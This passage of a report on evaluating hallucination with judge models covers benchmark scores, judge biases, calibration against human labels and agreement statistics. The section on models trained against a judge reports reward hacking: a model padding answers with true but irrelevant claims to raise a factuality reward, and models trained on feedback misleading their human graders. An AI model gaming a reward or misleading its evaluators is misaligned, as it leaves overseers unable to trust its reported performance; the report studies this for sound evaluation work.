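The true share of unsupported answers was 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimate was close only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Both judges agreed with people less often (76% and 72%) than a judge that marked every answer as supported would have (79%). Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose them using a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. But a score of 70% on this test does not necessarily mean that 30% of a model's answers contain an unsupported claim.

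The overall average also hides differences between the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro led the suite at launch with 68.8%, but it scored 69.0% on grounding, five points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 57.1% to 30.7% when answering from memory but lost by 36.2% to 69.9% when answering from a document. The grounding score is therefore a better guide than the average for someone choosing a model to answer questions about contracts.

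### Showing the judge what people flagged

Tamber and colleagues improved a judge without training it. When the judge grades a new summary of an article, their method, FaithJudge, adds other models' summaries of the same article to the judge's prompt. The prompt also includes the passages in those summaries that human annotators marked as hallucinations, the annotators' labels and the relevant parts of the article.

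The test used FaithBench, which has summaries of each of its 75 articles by ten different models. For each article, the judge saw human annotations for nine of the summaries and graded the tenth. Only summaries that people had labelled unwanted or consistent counted toward its score. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% under the best ordinary prompt to 84.0%. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (a sensitivity of 81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (a specificity of 87%). With more examples, it caught more errors but raised slightly more false alarms.

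With the examples, GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%. A majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, scored 80.2% on FaithBench, lower than o3-mini alone, though voting helped on some other datasets.

FaithJudge's better verdicts also produced a better ranking of the ten models. With every type of hallucination counted, its ranking differed from the human annotations on the order of six of the 45 pairs of models. Vectara's existing leaderboard, which used HHEM, differed on 16. Part of that gap may be because the leaderboard used a larger and easier set of articles than FaithBench.

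The examples probably help because different models tend to make errors on the same passages. The method's main limitation is that somebody must first annotate several summaries of every article. That is practical for a benchmark that will grade dozens of models on the same documents, but not for a company whose customers upload a new document every minute.

### Vectara's old and new datasets

Vectara started its public *Hallucination Leaderboard* in 2023. Each model summarised about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, and Vectara used HHEM to count the summaries that contained hallucinations. In November 2023, the hallucination rates were 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.1% for Llama 2 70B.

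As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top. With 1,000 articles, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 3% is about one percentage point, so the list could hardly separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo even at the start. A classifier's false alarms also matter more at such low rates, as do mistakes in an answer key.

Nearly two years after the launch, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and about half are dense material such as technical manuals. Among models that summarised at least 95% of the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

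Rates clearly vary more between models on the new test. But they don't show how much of the increase comes from harder articles, because the models differ from those tested in 2023, and Vectara also rewrote the prompt and now uses the commercial version of HHEM. The fairest comparison is within the new dataset, where rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

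Several reasoning models did badly on the new list. Reasoning may make models less faithful, or these models may include more inferences in their summaries. The prompt forbids such inferences, and HHEM may flag them even when they are correct. A single classifier's verdicts can't show which explanation is right.

Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports separately how often each model answered. A model could therefore improve its rate by declining to summarise the hardest articles, whereas FACTS Grounding would count those refusals against it. Neither benchmark penalises a model for copying sentences word for word, as long as the result answers the request. However, Vectara's new prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the original length, which rules out copying the whole article.

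### When the document contradicts what the model has learned

The museum's original leaflet misprints the date as 1899. A model that has learned the correct date may use it in the summary instead. The summary is then factual but unfaithful, and a faithfulness test counts the correction as an error. If models did this often, their scores would depend on how far each document agreed with their training data.

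Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, 2026) measured how often it happens. They started with short records (subject, relation, object) of facts about Czech and Slovak topics, such as local history and music. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real people, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented names. Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned the records into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. A judge model, Kimi K3, rated each text's faithfulness to the records from 1 to 5.

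The effect was very small. On matched items, the average was 4.49 for factual records, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The difference between factual and counterfactual records was 0.049 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, it was 0.177, but Kochelka and colleagues trust this figure less because DeepSeek's ratings matched human ratings less closely.

Llama 4 Scout occasionally corrected the records. When they dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it gave the real year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he hadn't been born yet. Such cases can have little effect on the average score. If one text in 80 fell from a perfect 5 to a 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.05.

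The models may also have lacked the knowledge to disagree with the records. A model that doesn't know when a battle took place has no reason to correct the date. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts partly because models are less likely to know them, and asked each model to classify the records as factual, fictional or counterfactual. The two largest models were right 52% and 54% of the time, and the smallest ones barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. However, the large models were almost as faithful to records they considered counterfactual (4.92) as to those they considered factual (4.94), which suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation.

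The result may not carry over to ordinary documents. A short record leaves little room for interpretation, but a long report may contradict itself or misstate a well-known fact in passing. The models also ran with reasoning off or at a low setting. An evaluator whose documents contradict common knowledge, such as revised medical guidelines, should test those cases separately.

### Does the test measure obedience?

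In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection to document-based tests. They argue that such tests are "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability", because a model must obey the instruction to use only the document. A model that adds that the Eiffel Tower is made of wrought iron, when the document doesn't mention it, has disobeyed the instruction but hasn't made anything up. They count a statement as a hallucination only if neither the document nor the model's learned knowledge supports it.

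They don't test how much this matters, but the FaithBench labels give a rough idea. Of the 547 summaries with any kind of problem, 84 (15%) had a benign addition as their most serious majority label, while 396 (72%) had an unwanted one. So true additions alone don't explain most of the failures in that dataset. The split could differ on easier articles, where models make fewer real mistakes.

Kochelka and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence on the same point. They repeated the test with a stricter prompt that told the models to treat every record as authoritative and not to correct or question it. The average score changed by only 0.012 points, and 88% of the texts got the same score as before. This suggests that the wording matters little once the prompt includes such an instruction. But the original prompt already told the models to use only the records, so the comparison doesn't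 show what would happen without any such instruction.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a FACTS Grounding or Vectara score as a measure of how often a model invents things in general. It matters much less to a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its refund policy. If the chatbot adds a rule that most shops have but the policy doesn't, the customer may be misled whether the chatbot ignored its instructions or made the rule up.

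To separate the two, an evaluator can give contradictions, false additions and true additions different labels, although distinguishing true additions from false ones requires evidence from outside the document. Running the same documents with and without the instruction would also help. If the instruction removes most of the true additions but leaves the contradictions, the contradictions are the better guide to how carefully the model reads.

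## How judge models get facts wrong

The newer FACTS judges passed many answers that people had found unsupported, even though the judges were given the source document. A judge that grades answers to open questions often has no such document. Some of its mistakes affect all the tested models about equally, but others favour particular models and so distort a comparison more.

### Questions the judge can't answer

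A judge that has learned the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower will accept that date and reject the right one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such errors in a judge's knowledge affect its judgments. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions for the study, with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, human experts marked the answers, and five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge marked single answers as right or wrong and, in a separate task, picked the right answer out of two.

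The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions that GPT-4o had itself answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Reference given to the judge | One answer, judge knew | One answer, judge didn't | Two answers, judge knew | Two answers, judge didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
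| Expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was not much better than chance at grading single answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its own answers were not an adequate reference because they were wrong on those questions. Giving it an expert's answer fixed most of the problem. Having an expert's answer also mattered more than the choice of judge. The small Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's answer agreed with the experts better than GPT-4o did without one.

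These judges date from 2024, and current models could probably answer more of the questions. But testing the strongest models requires questions that those models sometimes get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of the same ones wrong.

A judge model can do worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that people had deliberately made wrong. The wrong references lowered agreement mainly because they led the judges to reject correct answers. Such errors also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

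A model can also write the reference answer for experts to verify. With verified GPT-4o answers as references, kappa was 0.61, not far below the kappa with answers the experts wrote themselves. Checking a model's answer is usually quicker than writing one, and each question and answer in the finance set took about an hour to write, clean up and verify.

### When a judge grades its own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output. A high rate of self-preference can be fair. If the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and its rival 50%, an impartial judge should also choose the first model's answers more often.

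In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models prefer their own answers because those answers are better or because the judges are biased. They used maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and code, all of which have checkable answers. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own solution to a maths problem, it was the right one 97% of the time.

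A judge model can favour its own answer even when that answer is wrong. When only the other model's answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may not be favouring itself. If it can't solve the problem, it may also fail to recognize the right solution when the wrong answer comes from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeping the right answer the same. They count only a preference beyond the one in this control as self-preference.

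On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 19 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across all the repeated experiments, which included 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining 10.4% was real but uneven, and seven of the 11 models tested on MMLU still had a statistically significant preference for themselves. Some individual estimates are uncertain because strong models make few mistakes to study, and the MMLU figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from 50 questions.

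Most of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from the judge not knowing the correct answer, the problem Krumdick and colleagues measured. Replacing the judge with a model from another company removes only the smaller part, the actual self-preference. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

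### Judges that resemble the model under test

A judge may favour models that make the same mistakes as it does. Many leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but this wouldn't remove that bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how much its answers resembled the judge's. The judge then graded the free-text answers without an answer key.

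The similarity measure corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. It also distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong option from two that choose different wrong options.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After adjusting for the accuracy of the graded model, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

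In one case the effect reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. If these accuracies also hold for the free-text answers and the judge passed every right answer, it passed about 51% of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers but only 33% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The free-text accuracies could differ, which would change these estimates, but the change of format is unlikely to account for Llama's entire ten-point lead.

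One likely reason judge models get facts wrong is that they share mistakes with the models they grade. Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. Style may be another reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that an answer's style and the data from the later stages of a judge's training both influence the judge's preference for its own answers. An answer key directly addresses shared mistakes but would help less with style, because the judge still has to decide whether a differently worded answer matches the key.

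### Citations, tone and instructions

A hallucinating model may invent a source as well as a fact, and a judge that can't look anything up may take the source as evidence. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving a judge a right and a wrong answer to factual questions. They had a language model add academic jargon and fabricated studies and institutions to the wrong answer, and left the right one plain. In a separate test, they made the wrong answer sound certain and the right one hesitant.

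| Judge | Invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Each figure is the share of 500 pairs in which the judge chose the right answer, so Gemma did about as well as chance against invented citations. No test compared two plain answers. But the two tests drew on the same set of questions, so ignorance of the facts probably explains little of the gap between their scores.

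Adding a warning about false authority to the prompt corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes and introduced about three new ones. Having Claude criticize its own verdict afterwards corrected only 28. It typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

An answer's tone seems to affect judge models less than it used to, at least when one answer is plainly false. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), hedged or emphatic wording biased the model judges of the time, while human judges' accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 87.3% whatever the wording.

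A fabricated citation can make a claim less convincing to a model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested how seven models responded to true and false claims with real or fabricated citations attached. A fabricated citation on a true claim raised the rate of wrong responses by 3 to 22 percentage points. For GPT 5.4 mini, the rate rose from 18% to 37%. On false claims, fabricated citations made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to respond wrongly, possibly because the citations triggered closer checking. They made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini more likely to respond wrongly. The models were answering prompts, not grading for a benchmark, so the effect may differ in size for judges.

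If citations also bias a judge's grading of factual claims, the judge will make different errors on a model that cites sources than on one that doesn't. An evaluator can remove the citations before the judge grades the claims, and then check separately whether the cited works exist. The second check is needed because an invented source is itself a hallucination.

Labels on an answer can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges compared pieces of creative writing labelled as dating from 2025 or 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as an expert's. These labels are easy to hide, since the judge doesn't need to know who wrote an answer or when. The order and length of the answers can also sway a judge, and are harder to hide.

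The judge's instructions are another source of error. GPT-5.4 flagged far more under one of Valjakka and colleagues' two prompts than under the other. More elaborate instructions aren't always better. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared judge prompts on 48 tasks that people had also scored. Giving the judge a reference answer and asking for a verdict worked at least as well as a plain prompt. Giving it the reference and also asking for step-by-step reasoning worked worse than either.

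### When the evidence is missing

A judge model with a search engine or a list of facts can still lack the passage it needs to check a claim. It may then reject the claim for lack of evidence, as the checking model did when its search found nothing about Taylor Momsen, or accept it because nothing contradicts it.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the search finds nothing relevant for 20 of the claims, 2 of which are false. A judge that makes no other mistakes will report an error rate of 8% if it marks all 20 as true and 28% if it marks them as false. With a third label for insufficient evidence, it would report 8% false and 20% unresolved, so readers could see how much the result depends on the search. Models that write about obscure subjects will usually have a larger share of unresolved claims, so counting those claims as errors penalizes the models for their topics.

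A judge model can miss errors when it checks text against an incomplete list. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five judge models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. This can work well for known errors, but the list doesn't include new ones, so a later model that made only new mistakes would get a perfect score.

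Irrelevant evidence seems to do less harm than wrong evidence. When Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer to a different question, the average kappa was 0.50, about the same as with no reference. A partial record may be more dangerous because it looks relevant. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on two documents and a separate, incomplete record. Its results are in the same direction as those of earlier work, in which models followed a supplied signal over the evidence. In one earlier study it describes, judges that saw previous scores moved towards them, even when told to disregard them.

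### Models trained against a judge

If developers use a judge's score as a reward in training, and not just for evaluation, the model learns whatever raises the score, which can include exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to write long factual answers. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each one with search results. If F of the T claims have support, the full reward is

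reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR

where the first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights. The researchers trained versions with different terms switched on and measured the results on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o decided how often the new answers were better than the original model's.

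| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest precision and the most supported claims gave the least useful answers. It had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

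A model can also raise its precision by leaving claims out. Before the reward training, Chen and colleagues trained the model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The reward formula partly protects against this because it gives an answer with a single true claim a precision score of 1/2 and an answer with nine true claims 9/10. This may be why the precision reward alone didn't shorten the answers.

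All of this can happen even when the checker judges every claim correctly. The facts about immigration law were true, and the mistake was treating precision as a measure of the whole answer. Adding the preference term largely fixed the problem, but it introduced a second judge that training could also exploit. When the researchers gave detail ten times as much weight, the share of preferred answers dropped to 45.7% despite the preference term.

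The table also doesn't prove that the surviving claims were true. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and for the final evaluation, but both relied on the VeriScore method, and no people checked the answers. Some of the 23-point gain in precision could therefore come from claims that VeriScore tends to accept even when they are false. Training can teach a model to mislead its graders. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive, and human evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often. Developers should therefore not use the same judge to train a model and to report its error rate.

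### Which remedies work

Giving the judge a correct reference answer is the best-supported remedy, since it helps both when the judge doesn't know the answer and when it shares the mistake it is checking for. Even with a complete list of the known falsehoods, Monperrus's judges had F1 scores ranging from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini had made four mistakes in its own biography of Monperrus and GPT-4o mini had made none, so when the judges had a list, careful matching mattered more than knowing the subject. The main drawback is that someone must write or verify a reference for every question, which is impossible for live traffic.

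Monperrus also required each judge to quote the text that contained the false statement. A program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, and a person can check it in seconds. But a real quotation may not support the judge's verdict. Under this rule, GPT-5.2 had a precision of only 65%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. He didn't run the judges without the rule, so we can't tell from his results how much it helped. Quotation also helps little with unsupported claims, because there is no passage to quote when the source doesn't mention something.

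Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution against self-preference in the narrow sense, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest choosing a judge whose errors differ from those of the models it evaluates, rather than choosing by developer. The judge also has to be good at the subject, because a very different judge that can't answer the questions would be less biased towards some models but would often misjudge all of them.

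A panel of judges reduces the mistakes that its members make independently. If three judges each miss 20% of factual errors and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%. But if all three miss the same 10% of errors and the rest of their misses are independent, the majority misses about 13%, and adding judges that also miss those same errors cannot bring the figure below 10%.

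The evidence on panels is mixed. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, compared the marks a panel of judge models gave 50 answers with those of three legal experts. On 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on the expert, the panel's mark was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two. The comparison favors the panel, because combining several judges evens out their individual quirks, while each expert's marks were taken alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a language model's grades differed substantially from those of the examiners for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The two studies used different exams and judges, so comparing them doesn't show how much a panel helps.

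Money may be better spent on human labels than on more judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, used five human-labelled datasets to correct for each judge's bias. The largest error in its estimates was 1.2%, about half that of its best panel of 14 models.

### Ranking models with a flawed judge

Evaluators often defend an imperfect judge by saying that they only need to rank models, not measure their exact error rates. This defence is sound if the judge does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, because a model that makes more errors will then get more flags on average. The hypothetical judge at the start of this report halved the measured gap between two models but kept them in the right order.

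The condition is most plausible for two versions of one system that answer the same questions in a similar style. It is doubtful when one model is related to the judge, cites sources much more often, or was trained against a similar judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy varies across the evaluation set. Goel and colleagues' Qwen judge got the order itself wrong, and a larger sample of questions wouldn't have corrected it.

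A judge's high overall accuracy doesn't establish that it is equally accurate on every system it ranks. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports that its judge agreed with human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. It also cites the judge's agreement with four other judges as evidence that the rankings don't depend on the choice of judge. But all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so they don't establish the judge's accuracy on the other systems in the ranking, and judges that agree may share a bias.

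## Testing the judge against human labels

An evaluator can measure how often a judge is wrong by having people label some of the items it grades. These items and both sets of verdicts make up a calibration set. If the set is too small or the labels are careless, a poor judge can look good.

### Building a calibration set

The items should come from the task the evaluator will use the judge for. They should also come from every model in the comparison, because a judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

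The set also needs enough false claims. Suppose 8% of claims are false, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. A random sample of 200 claims will contain about 16 false ones, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points for sensitivity. With 1,000 claims and 80 false ones, the margin is still about 9 points, compared with 1.5 points for specificity.

People can find errors faster by concentrating on claims that the judge flagged, but this distorts the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity. If they label 100 flagged claims and 100 unflagged ones, about 54 of the flagged claims and two of the unflagged ones will be false. Calculating directly from these 200 claims would give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 68%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each labelled claim by the number of claims it represents.

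*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts to balance its samples in this way. In a sample of 101 claims, one annotator found 46 that were unsupported, and Gemini missed none of them. But Gemini had accepted only about 50 of the claims. Finding no errors among those 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to 6% among all the claims Gemini accepts, which could mean many missed errors.

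Annotators should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, because those verdicts might sway them. In *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination detection in English and Arabic, the annotator saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The verdicts from the judge, GPT-4o, matched the annotator's on 91.1% of 180 items, with a kappa of 0.82.

A second annotator shows how much agreement is realistic, provided both annotators label the same items. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people labelled the same 150 examples for hallucination. Their kappa with each other was 0.79, and their kappas with the judge were 0.80 and 0.86, so it would be hard to show with these labels that another judge is better. In the search audit, three judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the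 other on 90% to 95%, but the annotators labelled different samples. One annotator may have been more lenient, or one sample may have been harder.

The annotators can then discuss their disagreements, clarify the guidelines and have a third person decide the remaining cases.

The human labels should also be for the same unit as the final score, such as the whole answer. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains that most of a judge's small decisions can be correct while their combination is wrong. For example, if one flagged claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, a judge that wrongly flags only 2% of true claims will reject 33% of answers whose 20 claims are all true, assuming its errors are independent.

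Many disagreements come from the judge's instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to count only contradictions and false details, instead of anything missing from the reference answer, its kappa with human labels rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78, depending on which model wrote the answers. The same change lowered Llama 3 8B's kappa for answers from two of the three models, so evaluators need to test new instructions on the judge they plan to use. Because each rewrite fits the prompt more closely to the labels in hand, the final test needs items not used for tuning.

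### A case with 540 tuning items and 108 test items

Kochelka and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their study of whether models are less faithful to records that contradict what the models have learned. They rated 540 generated texts for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. They balanced the sample by language, model size and type of record. They also used a judge's first scores to include more unfaithful texts, because most texts in a random sample would have been perfect.

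They then rewrote the judge prompt repeatedly, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, until its scores matched the human ones more closely. They froze the prompt and rated another 108 texts. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human ratings, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A 1 against a 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

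| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 test items | Same score, test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa fell sharply on the new items, while the other judges' kappas barely changed or rose. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because they had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. With only 108 items, chance may also have contributed. They chose Kimi as the main judge because Claude, which agreed best with the human labels, would have cost too much to run on the full dataset.

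DeepSeek was within one point of the human rating on 80.9% of the tuning items, but this overall agreement didn't reveal its most important error. Its estimate of the penalty for counterfactual records was more than three times Kimi's.

Kimi's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.35 points on factual records but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the 0.05-point effect measured with Kimi, so the judge's bias could account for the whole effect. The bias may be smaller in the full dataset, because the human-rated sample was more difficult overall. An evaluator comparing two groups should check the judge's errors in each.

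Each text had one final human rating, which the annotators revised after discussing unclear cases, so the study has no measure of how well independent raters would agree. A quarter of the texts were in Upper Sorbian, which none of the annotators spoke, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak to check the facts.

### Why 93% agreement can be misleading

Suppose people label 1,000 claims and find 80 false ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94% gives these results:

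| | Judge flags as error | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| True claims | 55 | 865 | 920 |
| Total | 119 | 881 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 929 claims, or 93%, but a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 92%. Kappa shows the difference between them more clearly because it corrects for chance agreement. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement for the first judge, so its kappa is about 0.60, compared with 0 for the judge that flags nothing.

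Even a kappa of 0.60 doesn't show that 55 of the judge's 119 flags (46%) are wrong. Someone who reviewed every flag would spend nearly half their time on true claims.

Kappa also depends on how common false claims are. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.74 if half the claims were false, and 0.32 if only 2% were. Evaluators therefore can't fairly compare kappas from calibration sets with very different shares of false claims.

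*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J or by balanced accuracy, which ranks them identically. In one of its cases, 8.3% of the items violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 85%, while judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 92%. Judge B had higher raw accuracy (90% versus 85%), but judge A had a higher J (0.61 versus 0.49).

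J is the share of a true difference between two models that remains in the judge's flag rates. A 10-point difference would shrink to about 6 points with judge A and 5 with judge B. However, judge A's extra false alarms add random noise. At this violation rate, an evaluator would need about the same number of answers with either judge to detect a small difference between models, so judge A's advantage is smaller than it appears from J alone. An evaluator who pays people to review every flag might prefer judge B because it raises fewer false alarms.

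A judge can also agree with human labels on most answers and still give a heavily biased estimate of the error rate. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but flagged 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a judge with these rates would report an error rate of 13%.

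### Order, length and repeatability

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose the better of two answers. The pairs came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has experts' preferences between chatbot answers and allows ties, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

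On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but their kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 points for every judge, including the newest. It averaged 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and at that level 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. They excluded pairs that people had called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently included them when calculating kappa, so some of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties.

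The judges' rankings also varied by benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were near the top on all three benchmarks.

Repeatability was poor evidence of a judge's quality. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it favoured one position 69% of the time, while a judge without order bias would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability but favoured one position about 63% of the time. Some other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no order bias.

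Length bias was small. The correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions, though. The correlation also doesn't account for quality, so a fair judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were usually better.

They recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

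1. Report kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the order bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that order bias is below 0.10 (a preference of less than 60% for either position) before calling the judge reliable.

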